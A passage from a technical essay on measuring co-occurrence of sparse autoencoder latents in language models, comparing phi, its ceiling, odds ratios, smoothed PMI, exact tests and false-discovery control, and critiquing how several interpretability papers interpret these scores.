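A joint count cannot exceed the rarer latent's firing count. If j is the rarer latent, the largest possible p(i,j) is p(j), and the numerator of phi becomes p(j) − p(i)p(j), or p(j)(1 − p(i)). Dividing by phi's usual denominator gives

highest phi = √( p(j)(1 − p(i)) / (p(i)(1 − p(j))) ).

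Pair C's narrow latent fires 1,000 times, always alongside a broad latent that fires 100,000 times. The highest possible phi for two latents with these firing frequencies is √(0.001 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.999)) = 0.095, which is also pair C's actual phi.

When both latents are rare, the highest possible phi is close to the square root of the ratio of the lower firing rate to the higher. It is 0.50 if one latent fires four times as often as the other, 0.32 at ten times, 0.10 at a hundred times and 0.03 at a thousand times. A researcher who keeps only pairs with a phi above 0.2 therefore discards every pair whose rates differ by more than a factor of 25, even if the rarer latent fires only when the other does.

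*Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* (2019) gives a factorisation of phi that helps explain the low score. Phi equals the probability that j fires when i fires, minus the probability that j fires when i is silent, multiplied by a factor that depends only on how often each latent fires. For pair C, the difference is 0.01 and the factor is 9.49. With the latents swapped, the difference is 0.90 and the factor is 1/9.49. Both products are 0.095, the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.90. Phi therefore averages a very weak dependence in one direction with a very strong one in the other, and the paper argues that this makes it a poor measure of effect size.

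### Dividing phi by its ceiling

Psychologists found the same limit when correlating exam questions of different difficulty. Phi stays below 1 even if everyone who answers the hard question correctly also answers the easy one correctly. One remedy is to divide phi by its highest possible value. *Note on φ/φmax* (Cureton, 1959) gives formulas for a related statistic that can always reach both 1 and −1, and Davenport and El-Sanhurry (1991) review φ/φmax.

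The division simplifies a good deal. Phi and its ceiling have the same denominator, which cancels, leaving

phi / highest phi = (p(i,j) − p(i)p(j)) / (p(j) − p(i)p(j)) = (P(i given j) − p(i)) / (1 − p(i)).

Loevinger's H is the share of the rarer latent's firings on which the other latent also fires, rescaled to be 0 when they fire together as often as chance predicts and 1 when the rarer latent never fires without the other. *On Association Coefficients for 2×2 Tables* (Warrens, 2008) showed that phi, Cohen's kappa and the rest of their family all become H when corrected for chance and for their maximum value.

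The ratio is useful for finding nested latents. It raises pair C's score from 0.095 to 1. Unlike the overlap coefficient, it also gives 0 when a rare latent is paired with an unrelated one that fires on 95% of tokens.

But it also gives 1 to a pair of perfect duplicates, so it cannot separate duplication from nesting. And a score of 1 may describe a weak association. *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* makes this objection to Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which likewise always reaches 1 at the strongest association the margins allow, and calls such a scale "worthless without additional information". With rates of 0.8 and 0.1, gamma is 1 when phi is only 0.17, and −1 when phi is −0.67.

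Small counts can also make unrelated latents appear to fire together. Suppose 1,000 unrelated latents each fire twice in the sample, and a broad latent fires on a tenth of tokens. By chance, about ten of the 1,000 will fire both times on tokens where the broad latent fires, and so get the maximum score of 1.

The ratio uses only the usual four counts, so it takes almost no extra compute. It is useful when searching for broad and narrow latents, with a minimum firing count for the rarer latent and the raw phi alongside. It should be used only for positive associations. Dividing a negative phi by the absolute value of the lowest phi that the firing rates allow would give −1 to every pair that never fires together. This includes two latents that each fire 100 times in a million tokens, which would fire together only 0.01 times on average by chance.

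### The floor of phi

If two latents never fire together, p(i,j) is 0 and the numerator of phi is −p(i)p(j). Dividing by the denominator gives

lowest phi = −√( p(i)p(j) / ((1 − p(i))(1 − p(j))) ),

provided the two rates add up to no more than 1. (Above that, the latents must overlap somewhere.) For two rare latents the floor is about minus the geometric mean of their rates, hence the −0.003 given earlier for two latents with the average rate in Levinson's autoencoder.

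Phi cannot fall far below zero when latents fire rarely, so a few pairs with larger positive values can offset many slightly negative ones. Suppose a corpus covers ten topics of equal size, and each latent fires in only one topic, on 3.1% of that topic's tokens and independently of the other latents there. A tenth of all pairs share a topic, and each of these has a lift of 10 and a phi of 0.028. The other nine tenths never fire together and have a phi of −0.003. The average phi is zero, but 90% of pairs score below zero because their latents respond to different kinds of text, not because one suppresses the other.

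### Negative association from a fixed number of active latents

A limit on how many latents can fire creates some negative association of its own, as in the earlier example with 6 of 16 entries active. Iacus and Qi derive the size of the effect for their 16-bit document codes. Let S be the number of active bits in a document, and p(k) the share of documents in which bit k is active. Then

Var(S) = Σ p(k)(1 − p(k)) + 2 Σ cov(k,l),

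where the second sum runs over all pairs of bits. If S never varies, the left side is 0 and the covariances must cancel the variances. With K interchangeable bits, each with variance v and each pair with covariance c, this means Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0, so the correlation c/v is −1/(K − 1). For 16 bits that is −0.067.

Their codes come close to this. The training target was six active bits, and 87% of the AG News articles have between five and seven. Var(S) is 1.067, whereas independent bits with the same frequencies would give 3.732. The 120 covariances therefore sum to −1.333, and the average phi is −0.048.

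The average pair in this code has a phi of −0.05, so that value is little evidence of what the two bits mean. Iacus and Qi identified three groups of bits that tend to be active together. Even inside these groups, eight pairs had a negative phi, between −0.080 and −0.016, a range that includes the overall average. But the limit cannot fully explain the phi values, because their average absolute value was about 0.12 across the fits, two and a half times the effect of the limit. The identity constrains only the sum of the covariances, so it cannot show which pairs are negative because of the limit and which because of their content.

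For 20,480 interchangeable latents, −1/(K − 1) is only about −0.00005.

### What Levinson found across 209 million pairs

In the GPT-2 large autoencoder, 75.7% of the roughly 209 million latent pairs have a phi below zero. The median is about −0.0005, and the mean is slightly positive because of a long right tail that reaches about 0.13. Levinson attributes the negative majority to sparsity, arguing that sparse activations in a large dictionary cannot make many pairs positive at once.

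The limit on active latents explains little of this. For interchangeable latents, its effect is a tenth of the median. BatchTopK also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. By the variance identity, the covariances add up to more than zero if the standard deviation of that number is above about 8 (the square root of the L0 of 64), and the slightly positive mean suggests something like this is happening. The negative majority more plausibly comes from latents that respond to different text, as in the ten-topic example.

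The median is hard to interpret without the firing rates. Levinson counted joint firings over 35 million tokens. Two latents with the average firing rate would have a phi of −0.0005 if they fired together about 287 times, mildly below the 342 expected by chance. Two latents that each fire on one token in 2,000 would have the same phi if they never fired together, compared with about 9 joint firings expected by chance.

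### Whether firing rates alone can move phi

Levinson evaluates a training method that discourages latents whose decoder columns are easy to rebuild from a small set of shared directions. The method lowered the average absolute value of phi by 7.5% compared with an ordinary autoencoder. Levinson argues that phi already takes firing rates into account, so "firing-rate changes alone cannot move it".

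This is true of unrelated latents, whose phi is 0 at every rate, but not of related ones. The table shows an invented pair over 1,000,000 tokens, before and after deleting some firings at random, regardless of whether the other latent fires.

| Change | i fires | j fires | Both fire | Lift | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Each latent loses half its firings | 500 | 500 | 125 | 500 | 0.25 |
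| Latent j loses nine tenths of its firings | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 500 | 0.16 |

Lift stays at 500 in all three rows, while phi falls by as much as two thirds. In general, if randomly deleting firings leaves a fraction p of one latent's firings and a fraction q of the other's, phi is multiplied by about √(pq) for rare latents.

Levinson's examples include a case of this. An ordinary autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B had a latent for "flash" meaning something sudden, and the new method produced a separate latent for Adobe Flash. The phi between the two was 0.173, which Levinson attributes to how rarely the software sense occurs. By the ceiling formula, 0.173 is the highest phi possible when one latent fires about 3% as often as the other. Phi alone can't show whether the software latent fires that rarely and only alongside the general one, or fires more often and overlaps with it only partly.

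Levinson has a better defence of the 7.5% than the one about phi. Both autoencoders have the same L0, so their mean firing rates are equal, and Levinson reports that the spread and shape of the rates are closely matched. But the match has to be very close, because average phi falls when rates become more unequal around the same mean. If the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve and each pair keeps its lift, widening the curve's standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.6, in natural-log units, would lower the average size of phi by 7.5% without any change in what the latents represent.

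The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. The ordinary autoencoder in the comparison had an average of 0.00227, against about 0.00210 for the new method. Four other ordinary autoencoders that Levinson trained independently averaged 0.00215, with a spread of only 0.00001, so the reduction against those is about 2%. A separate test gives stronger evidence for the method. In it, a language model uses a latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score, which does not depend on phi, rose from 0.230 to 0.248.

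The ceiling can also help check claims that one latent has split into several. If an old latent divides cleanly into rare new latents that never fire together, each new latent's squared phi with the old one is roughly its share of the old latent's firings, so the squares should add up to at most about 1. Levinson's three latents for the word "let" (suggesting, changing the subject, giving permission) have phi values of 0.692, 0.486 and 0.435 with the original. Their squares add up to 0.90, which fits a clean split.

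The "cookies" example fits less well. Levinson describes a clean division between baking and web browsing, with phi values of 0.741 for the baking latent and 0.875 and 0.621 for two web latents. The squares of these values add up to 1.70. Any two columns that correlate with a third at 0.741 and 0.875 must correlate with each other at 0.32 or more, so the baking latent and the stronger web latent fire together on many tokens, though possibly at very different strengths.

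### The odds ratio and the affinity index

The odds ratio takes a different approach. Where j fires, the odds of i firing are the number of windows with both latents divided by the number with only j. Where j is silent, they are the number with only i divided by the number with neither. The odds ratio is one divided by the other, which comes to

(both × neither) / (only i × only j).

Pair B, with 50 joint firings out of 100 for each latent, has an odds ratio of 50 × 999,850 / (50 × 50), or about 20,000. The odds ratio also equals lift multiplied by the share of windows in which neither latent fires, divided by (1 − P(i given j)) × (1 − P(j given i)). It is therefore close to lift for rare latents that share few of their firings, and it favours rare latents in the same way. For example, the latents in Pair D fire together only once, but the pair has an odds ratio over 12,000.

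The odds ratio has the advantage of staying the same when a whole row or column of the table is multiplied by a constant. This helps when a researcher has chosen the text deliberately. Random text contains few firings of a rare latent, so a researcher may collect passages where it fires and add a small random sample of everything else. For the pair in the first row of the last table, keeping every token on which j fires but only 1% of the others lowers lift from 500 to 11 and raises phi from 0.50 to 0.69, while the odds ratio stays at 1,997. The odds ratio is the right choice for samples built like this. It has less advantage over lift for counts from ordinary text, and *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* mentions a continuing debate over the odds ratio and the relative risk, a simpler ratio of two probabilities.

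Zero counts are a problem for odds ratios in sparse data. Pair C has an infinite odds ratio because its narrow latent never fires alone. The usual fix is to add a half to each of the four cells, but this fails badly for rare latents. Two unrelated latents that each fire 100 times in a million tokens will almost always have a joint count of zero, and after the fix their odds ratio is about 49.

In *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) use a log odds ratio to measure how strongly two species occur together. Species correspond to latents, and sites to windows. If species B occupies a site with probability p₁ when species A is there and p₂ when it is not, their affinity index is α = log( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) ). They estimate α by holding the number of sites and both species' totals fixed and choosing the value that makes the observed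 joint count most likely. When the species occur independently, the estimates centre on 0 regardless of how common the species are.

A reanalysis of plant records from 16 islands of the Tuscan Archipelago, covering 1,831 species in two periods, used α instead of the Jaccard index. An earlier study using the Jaccard index had found that plant communities were more stable on more isolated islands, the opposite of what ecological theory predicts. With α, the trend reversed. The Jaccard index had been higher on islands with more species, partly because having more species makes a larger overlap likely by chance.

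The index works less well for autoencoder latents than for island plants because latents occur much more rarely. Its estimate is infinite whenever the joint count is as large or as small as the two latents' firing counts allow. Mainali and colleagues replace infinite values with ±log(4N²), which is ±29 for a million tokens. Pair C scores 29, and so would a latent that fired only twice, both times alongside the broad one. Nearly all pairs of unrelated latents that each fire 100 times would score −29. Computed over tokens for a whole dictionary, the index would mostly take one of these two extreme values.

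The index α works better with wider windows, such as sentences or chapters, where latents are present in at least several percent of windows and all four cells have reasonable counts. *CooccurrenceAffinity* (Mainali and Slud, 2025) describes an R package that computes it. Computing α takes a numerical search for each pair, and the plain log odds ratio is nearly the same when the cells are large, so α is most useful for a shortlist of pairs or a corpus with few windows.

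### Shuffling the firings

A researcher can also simulate how often two latents would fire together by chance, by shuffling latent j's column of zeros and ones and counting the joint firings again. Shuffling preserves each latent's total number of firings but removes any relation between the two.

A single pair needs no simulation, because its joint count after a shuffle of whole columns follows the hypergeometric distribution, with mean n(i) × n(j) / N. Subtracting this mean from the observed count and dividing by the distribution's standard deviation gives exactly phi × √(N − 1), so the shuffle adds no information beyond phi and N. Fisher's exact test uses the same null distribution and is practical at this scale. *Modules of co-occurrence in the cyanobacterial pan-genome reveal functional associations between groups* describes running it on all 1.7 billion pairs of gene groups in a set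 of bacteria, about eight times as many pairs as in Levinson's autoencoder.

Mainali and colleagues assume that every site is equally likely to receive a species when they argue that the hypergeometric distribution is the only correct reference. Tokens do not meet this condition, because firings cluster by document and topic. Shuffling becomes worthwhile when it preserves this clustering. For example, a researcher can shift j's firings by a random number of tokens within each document, wrapping around at the end. Each latent then keeps its total in every document and most of its bursts, so any co-firing in excess of the shuffled counts must come from how the firings line up within documents.

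Lift also depends on how the number of active latents varies across tokens. Suppose half of all tokens have 16 active latents and half have 48, and the latents are otherwise unrelated. The average pair then has a lift of 1.25. Iacus and Qi point out that judging individual pairs in their codes would require a reference that preserves both the number of active bits in each document and the frequency of each bit. Repeated swaps can produce such a reference. Each swap takes two documents and two bits, where one document has only the first of the two bits active and the other has only the second, and exchanges them. This leaves both totals unchanged.

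Their code has about 760,000 active entries across 127,600 documents, so thousands of shuffled copies are feasible. Levinson's 35 million tokens have over 2 billion active entries. For a dataset that large, an approximation that takes less computation is to group tokens by how many latents are active, calculate the expected count within each group, and add the results. In the example above, this would bring the lift back to 1.

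### Smoothing PMI

PMI handles nested latents with very different firing rates better than phi does, but it gives very high scores to rare pairs on little evidence. *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* reports a similar problem in epidemiology, where the ratio of observed to expected counts becomes unduly large for rare diseases, and filters pairs by expected count, with the cutoff at 1. That cutoff would be severe as a minimum for latents, because it would remove pair B, whose latents fired together 50 times against an expected 0.01, along with pair D, whose expected count is 0.0001.

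A gentler correction adds the same constant to the observed and expected counts before taking the logarithm:

smoothed PMI = log₂( (n(i,j) + λ) / (n(i) × n(j) / N + λ) ).

With λ = 1, pair D falls from 13.3 bits to 1.0, while pair C stays at 3.3. Two rare latents that never fire together score close to 0, where plain PMI gives minus infinity, and a pair with no joint firings against an expected 10 still scores −3.5. Here are the four pairs under the corrections covered so far:

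| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Phi divided by its ceiling | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 19,997 | infinite | 12,345 |
| Affinity index | 0 | 9.9 | 29.0 | 9.4 |
| Smoothed PMI, λ = 1 (bits) | 0 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

Smoothed PMI is the only one that puts the well-supported pairs B and C clearly above D, without giving C the maximum.

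Another common but milder version multiplies PMI by a discount such as n(i,j) / (n(i,j) + 1). This halves D's score to 6.6 bits, which is still above C's.

Smoothing corrects for weak evidence, but PMI still cannot exceed the logarithm of 1 divided by the higher firing rate. Smoothing also has less effect as the corpus grows. If pair D fired together ten times in a corpus ten times as large, its smoothed PMI would rise from 1.0 to 3.5 bits. Comparisons between corpora therefore need equal amounts of text, or a λ that grows in proportion to N. Smoothing takes one extra addition per count, and any dictionary-wide ranking by PMI should include it.

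### Latents that fire almost everywhere

No correction makes a very dense latent comparable with the rest. If latent i fires on 95% of tokens and latent j on one in a thousand, their lift cannot exceed 1.05 and their phi must lie between −0.14 and 0.007. These measures can therefore show that i and j fire together less often than expected by chance, but hardly ever that they do so more often.

For a latent like this, the tokens where it doesn't fire are the informative ones. Swapping its zeros and ones gives a "latent" that is active on 5% of tokens. Its phi with every other latent keeps the same size but changes sign, while its lift can now reach 20. A researcher can then see which latents fire when the dense one does not.

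For latents that fire on between a tenth and a half of tokens, recording only whether each one fired discards too much information for either version to help. Correlating activation strengths on the tokens where both latents fire works better for pairs of these dense latents. This is practical because there are few such pairs, only about 0.04% of the total in the earlier calculation for a 32,768-latent autoencoder. Pairs of a dense latent and a rarer one can stay in the main analysis if the measure corrects for chance.

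## Sampling error for rare latents

Smoothing lowers the score of a pair like D but doesn't show how far that score could be from the true value. D's latents each fire ten times in a million tokens and coincide once. Another million tokens of similar text might contain no joint firings, or three. If joint firings are rare, independent events, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a range for the long-run average. A count of 1 or more would occur less than 2.5% of the time if the average were below 0.025 per million tokens, and so would a count of 1 or fewer if the average were above 5.6, so the 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing both ends by D's expected count of 0.0001 gives a lift between about 250 and 56,000, and a PMI between about 8 and 16 bits.

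The joint count limits the precision of every score because it is the smallest of the counts that matter. Neither firing count can be below it, and N is in the millions. The relative error of a count k is roughly 1/√k, so precision improves slowly:

| Joint count | 95% interval | Width of the interval in PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 1.9 |
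| 30 | 20 to 43 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 0.6 |

Pair B, with 50 joint firings, has a PMI between 11.9 and 12.7 bits. For pair D, scores based on shares of firings, such as phi, are no more reliable than PMI. With one shared firing out of ten, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so D's phi could range from almost 0 to 0.45.

The Poisson interval is wrong for pair C because the joint count is already at its maximum of 1,000, the number of times the narrow latent fires, and the interval extends above it. A binomial interval stays within that limit. It runs from 99.6% to 100% for the share of the narrow latent's firings that coincide with the broad one's.

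### Small counts are the normal case

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the input of a feed-forward layer and another on its output, in three Pythia language models. For each pair of input and output latents, they counted the tokens on which the derivative of the output latent with respect to the input latent was non-zero. That derivative can be non-zero only where both latents fire, so this is effectively a count of how often they fire together, though the two latents come from different autoencoders. Over 10,000 web documents, the median counts for the three models were 3, 2 and 6. The means were 179, 63 and 119, because a few pairs fire together very often.

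These medians appear to leave out pairs that never fire together. If the documents contained about 5 million tokens, and 32 latents fired per token in each autoencoder, there would be about 5 billion joint firings. At an average of 179 per pair, they would belong to about 29 million pairs. That is under 3% of the 1.07 billion possible pairs in the smallest model, so the median over all pairs would be zero.

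In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) found the same scarcity when comparing latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small. They warn that a correlation based on fewer than about 10 joint firings might be spurious. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs had 10 or fewer joint firings in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million.

Sampling error gets worse as autoencoders get wider. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out that a TopK autoencoder has at most N × k firings over N examples, however many latents it has. With k at 32, a million tokens contain at most 496 million joint firings. That is an average of 3.7 per pair with 16,384 latents, 0.9 with 32,768 and 0.06 with 131,072, because doubling the width quadruples the number of pairs.

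### Chance coincidences among millions of pairs

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134,209,536 pairs. Suppose every latent fired ten times in a million tokens, independently of all the others. Each pair would have a one in 10,000 chance of firing together at least once, so about 13,400 pairs would do so. Each of these would have a PMI of at least 13.3 bits, higher than pair B's 12.3, so chance pairs would fill the top of a list ranked by PMI. The expected number of pairs firing together twice is only about 0.5, so a second joint firing is far stronger evidence of a real association than the first.

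Small counts can also make unrelated latents seem to avoid each other. Clarke and colleagues compared observed and expected co-firing in GPT-2 Small on a sample of about 2 million tokens. About 30 latents fire per token in their wider autoencoders. In the widest, which has 49,152 latents, two unrelated latents with the average firing rate would fire together 0.76 times on average in that sample. The actual count must be a whole number, and for 47% of such pairs it would be zero, below the expected value. Clarke and colleagues note that whole-number counts produce spikes in their plots for very rare latents. Part of the apparent avoidance in wide autoencoders is therefore sampling error. The comparison is much sounder for their narrowest autoencoder, which has 64 times fewer latents.

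Choosing the best match for each latent raises scores in the same way. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared an autoencoder for Mamba-130m, a recurrent language model, with one for the transformer Pythia-70m. For each of 12,288 Mamba latents, they found the highest Jaccard index with any of 32,768 Pythia latents over 10 million tokens. All but three of these maxima were between 0.35 and 0.41. They interpret this as strong alignment between the models.

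Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no null distribution and suggest building one from random pairs. But each of their scores is the highest of 32,768, so a fair null would break the alignment between the two sets of firings and then also take the highest of 32,768 scores for each latent. Firing rates matter too, because two unrelated latents that each fire on 55% of tokens have a Jaccard index of about 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues counted any value above zero as firing, which can make latents very dense in an autoencoder trained with a penalty on activation size. Without the firing rates or a null distribution, a score of 0.38 is weak evidence of alignment.

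### How much text is enough

To show that two latents fire together more often than chance, a researcher needs enough text to observe a target number of joint firings. The number of tokens required is that target divided by the joint firing rate. To show that they fire together less often than chance, the sample must be large enough that several joint firings would be expected if the latents were independent. If the expected count is 3, the probability of observing none under independence is about 5%.

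| Firing rate of each latent | Tokens for 30 joint firings, if the latents share a tenth of their firings | Tokens for 3 joint firings by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0031 (the average in Levinson's autoencoder) | 97,000 | 310,000 |
| 0.001 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 0.0001 | 3 million | 300 million |
| 0.00001 | 30 million | 30 billion |

When latents become ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as much text to measure that they fire together more often than chance, but a hundred times as much to show that they do so less often than chance. If two latents each fire on one token in 100,000, we would expect them to fire together by chance only once in 10 billion tokens. In an ordinary sample, their joint count will almost certainly be zero, whether they fire independently or less often together than chance.

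Searching a whole dictionary for pairs that fire together less often than chance takes still more text. If each pair of independent latents had a 5% probability of never firing together, millions of unrelated pairs would show a count of zero. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm among 134 million pairs below 5% requires an expected count of about 22 co-firings per pair. In Levinson's 35 million tokens, only pairs with a typical firing rate above about 0.0008 reach that level.

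Balcells and colleagues tested whether 10 million tokens were enough by recomputing their correlations on 100 million. The mean absolute difference between corresponding entries was only 0.00019. This suggests that the matrix as a whole is stable, but the mean could hide large changes in a few entries because most are close to zero in both versions. If one latent pair in 10,000 had changed by 0.5, or about 60,000 for each pair of layers, that would have added only 0.00005 to the mean difference. A better test would compare scores only for the pairs that ranked highest in the smaller sample.

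### Minimum counts

The simplest safeguard is to drop pairs with too few joint firings, using a minimum that depends on the size of the corpus. *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization* (2013) computed PMI for object names within 20-word windows in a few billion web documents, and discarded pairs that appeared together fewer than a million times. In a corpus that large and noisy, even bizarre pairs recur many times.

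A fixed minimum also treats rare and common latents very differently. If two latents fire ten times each, three joint firings are very strong evidence of association, assuming tokens are independent. Two unrelated latents that fire at Levinson's average rate would fire together about ten times in a million tokens by chance. A minimum of ten joint firings therefore excludes the first pair and includes the second about half the time.

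Requiring a minimum joint count also inflates the scores of the pairs that pass. A pair with a long-run average of 5 joint firings per sample reaches a minimum of 10 in only about 3% of samples, and in all of those its lift is at least twice the true value. The minimum also removes every pair that never fires together, so a search for pairs that fire together less often than chance needs a minimum on the expected count instead.

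Another option is to set a minimum firing rate for each latent. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) kept latents that were active on between 0.1% and 98% of tokens, and studied 2,048 of an autoencoder's 24,576. When both latents in a pair fire on at least 0.1% of tokens, the expected number of joint firings in a million tokens is at least one, so the scores are at least moderately stable. The drawback is that this excludes rare latents, which are often the most specific. Weeber, Vos and Baayen, in *Extracting the Lowest-Frequency Words*, object to dropping rare words in medical text analysis, where many terms for side effects appear fewer than five times. They kept words of all frequencies and used Fisher's exact test and the log-likelihood ratio.

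### Exact tests and likelihood ratios

The p-value of Fisher's exact test is the probability that randomly shuffled firings would give a joint count at least as high as the observed one. Each latent in pair D fires on ten of a million tokens, and the probability that their shuffled firings would coincide at least once is about 0.0001. The test needs no minimum count because it uses no large-sample approximation.

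Many older tests assume that counts are roughly normally distributed, including Pearson's chi-squared test, whose statistic equals N × phi² for a two-by-two table. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, showed that this assumption fails badly for rare words. If a word appears 0.01 times on average in 100 words of text, the probability of seeing it at least once is 0.0099, but the normal approximation gives about 3 × 10⁻²³. At an average of 0.1, the approximation is still off by a factor of about 40.

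Dunning proposed a likelihood ratio instead. It compares how probable the data are if j fires at the same rate whether or not i fires, with how probable they are if the two rates may differ. For a two-by-two table, the statistic is

G² = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected),

with the sum running over all four cells, and a cell with an observed count of zero contributing nothing. If the latents are independent, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 has a p-value below 0.05.

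| Pair | Pearson's chi-squared | G² | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 250,000 | 813 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ |
| C | 9,009 | 4,614 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| D | 9,998 | 16.6 | 0.0001 |

Pearson's statistic is higher for D, which has one coincidence, than for C, which has a thousand. G² is far lower for D than for B or C. For D, the chi-squared approximation to G² gives a p-value of about 0.00005, half the exact value, while the same approximation to Pearson's statistic gives one below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

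Dunning also simulated G² and found that it closely matched the theoretical distribution over six powers of ten in significance. But the rarer event in that simulation had an expected count of about 1, which is 10,000 times pair D's. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, compared G² with Fisher's test on pairs of words from two languages, and noted that the use of G² remained controversial. A practical compromise for latents is to compute G² for every pair, and Fisher's test for pairs that pass a first screen and have an expected count below 1.

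A small p-value is evidence that an association exists, but the association may be weak. Two latents that each fire on 10% of a million tokens, with 10,500 joint firings against an expected 10,000, have a lift of only 1.05. Their G² is about 30, nearly twice D's. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, it would be about 300. Ranking a dictionary's pairs by G² therefore puts common latents at the top, much as ranking by joint count does.

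Dividing G² by the amount of text, N, doesn't solve this. G² equals 2N times the mutual information between the two binary columns, in nats. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups latents by this mutual information divided by the geometric mean of the two columns' entropies, which measure how unpredictable each latent is. The normalised value is 0.40 for B, 0.066 for D and 0.046 for C. Dividing by N removes the information about how much evidence there is, so D again ranks above C. It is better to use the test to decide which pairs to keep and a measure of strength to rank them.

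### Shrinkage as a statement about uncertainty

The smoothed PMI that adds λ to the observed and expected counts can be interpreted as the logarithm of an estimated lift. Suppose that, before seeing the data, we assume a pair's lift follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/λ. After we observe a joint count n(i,j) against an expected count E, the updated distribution has mean (n(i,j) + λ) / (E + λ), the quantity inside the logarithm of smoothed PMI. The updated distribution also gives an interval for the lift.

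With λ = 1, the updated distribution gives pair D a lift between 0.24 and 5.6 (−2.0 to 2.5 bits), so the data don't rule out independence. The interval for pair B is 5.2 to 6.0 bits. Ranking pairs by the lower end of this interval is a simple way to favor well-supported associations.

The assumption behind λ = 1 is unrealistic for rare latents. It implies that a lift above 10 has a probability of about one in 22,000, although strongly related latents can have lifts in the thousands. Smoothing therefore cuts pair B's lift from 5,000 to about 50. The smoothed score is useful for ranking pairs, but the unsmoothed lift and its interval are better for reporting effect size.

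Shrinkage is useful here only if its strength depends on the joint count. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) proposes replacing each noisy edge weight in a graph of input features, rather than latents, with α × weight + (1 − α) × average weight. If α is the same for every pair, this moves all the scores towards the average without changing their order, so an accidental pair at the top of a list would stay there.

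### Controlling false discoveries

A p-value of 0.0001 is strong evidence for a pair chosen in advance, but almost no evidence for one found by searching 134 million pairs. The Bonferroni correction, a strict one, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive in this dictionary at or below 5%, a pair needs a p-value below 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If two latents each fire ten times in a million tokens, two joint firings give a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁹, which misses the cutoff, and three give 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, which passes.

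Researchers building a list of candidates can usually tolerate some errors if they know the proportion. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. For latents it works as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m pairs, and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the acceptable share of false positives, q, such as 0.05.
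3. Find the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r / m.
4. Accept the first r pairs.

Whether pair D passes then depends on the other pairs. With m at 134 million and q at 0.05, a p-value of 0.0001 passes only if about 268,000 pairs have p-values at least that small. About 13,400 of those, or 5%, would be expected by chance. Nearly all of these false positives would be pairs like D, with p-values close to the cutoff, and almost all pairs like B would be genuine. The share of false positives can therefore be much higher among the rarest latents than the 5% for the whole list, so it is safer to apply the procedure separately to groups of pairs with similar expected counts.

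The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. Tests on pairs that share a latent are not independent. A more conservative version allows any dependence by dividing q by about ln(m) + 0.58, which is 19 for this dictionary.

Moradi suggests permutation p-values with false-discovery control over all pairs, which is feasible for the hundreds or thousands of features considered there. A dictionary-wide search would need many more shuffles, because it requires p-values far below 0.001, which is about the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can give. The p-values from an exact test are not limited by the number of shuffles.

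*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses false-discovery control to find individual latents that carry information about a label. It compares the latents with knockoffs, which are artificial copies that preserve the dependencies among the latents but have no direct link to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it is more informative about the label than its copy by a large enough margin. The method first keeps only the latents with the highest average activation, because estimating the dependencies among tens of thousands of latents is impractical. That step would remove most of the rare latents that make pair scores unreliable, and the method would have to be redesigned to test pairs.

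### Tokens from one document are not separate draws

All the calculations so far treat tokens as independent. Dunning made the same assumption for words. He acknowledged that neighbouring words depend on one another and that word frequencies change with topic, but argued that the dependence fades quickly with distance. The assumption is harder to justify for latents, because they tend to fire in bursts and respond to a vector that carries information about the preceding text.

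Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Latent i fires 100 times in each of ten documents, and latent j does the same in ten documents chosen independently. Both fire 1,000 times in total, so their expected joint count is 1. About 90% of such pairs share no document and have a joint count of zero. Most of the others share one document, where they fire together about ten times by chance. The average is still 1, but the variance is about 10.6, compared with about 1 if each latent's firings were spread at random over the corpus.

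Fisher's test on tokens gives ten joint firings a p-value of about one in nine million, but about 5% of unrelated pairs of this kind would have ten or more. In a dictionary of 16,384 such latents, that is about 7 million pairs. No correction for multiple tests would remove most of them, because each correction starts from the wrong p-values. Joint firings that all fall in one document should count as a single event, so the test should be run on documents. One shared document, when 0.1 are expected, has a p-value of about 0.1.

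Counting the documents in which a pair fires together is thus a useful first check. Another is an effective joint count, which comes from a standard formula in survey statistics. If c(d) is the number of joint firings in document d, the effective count is

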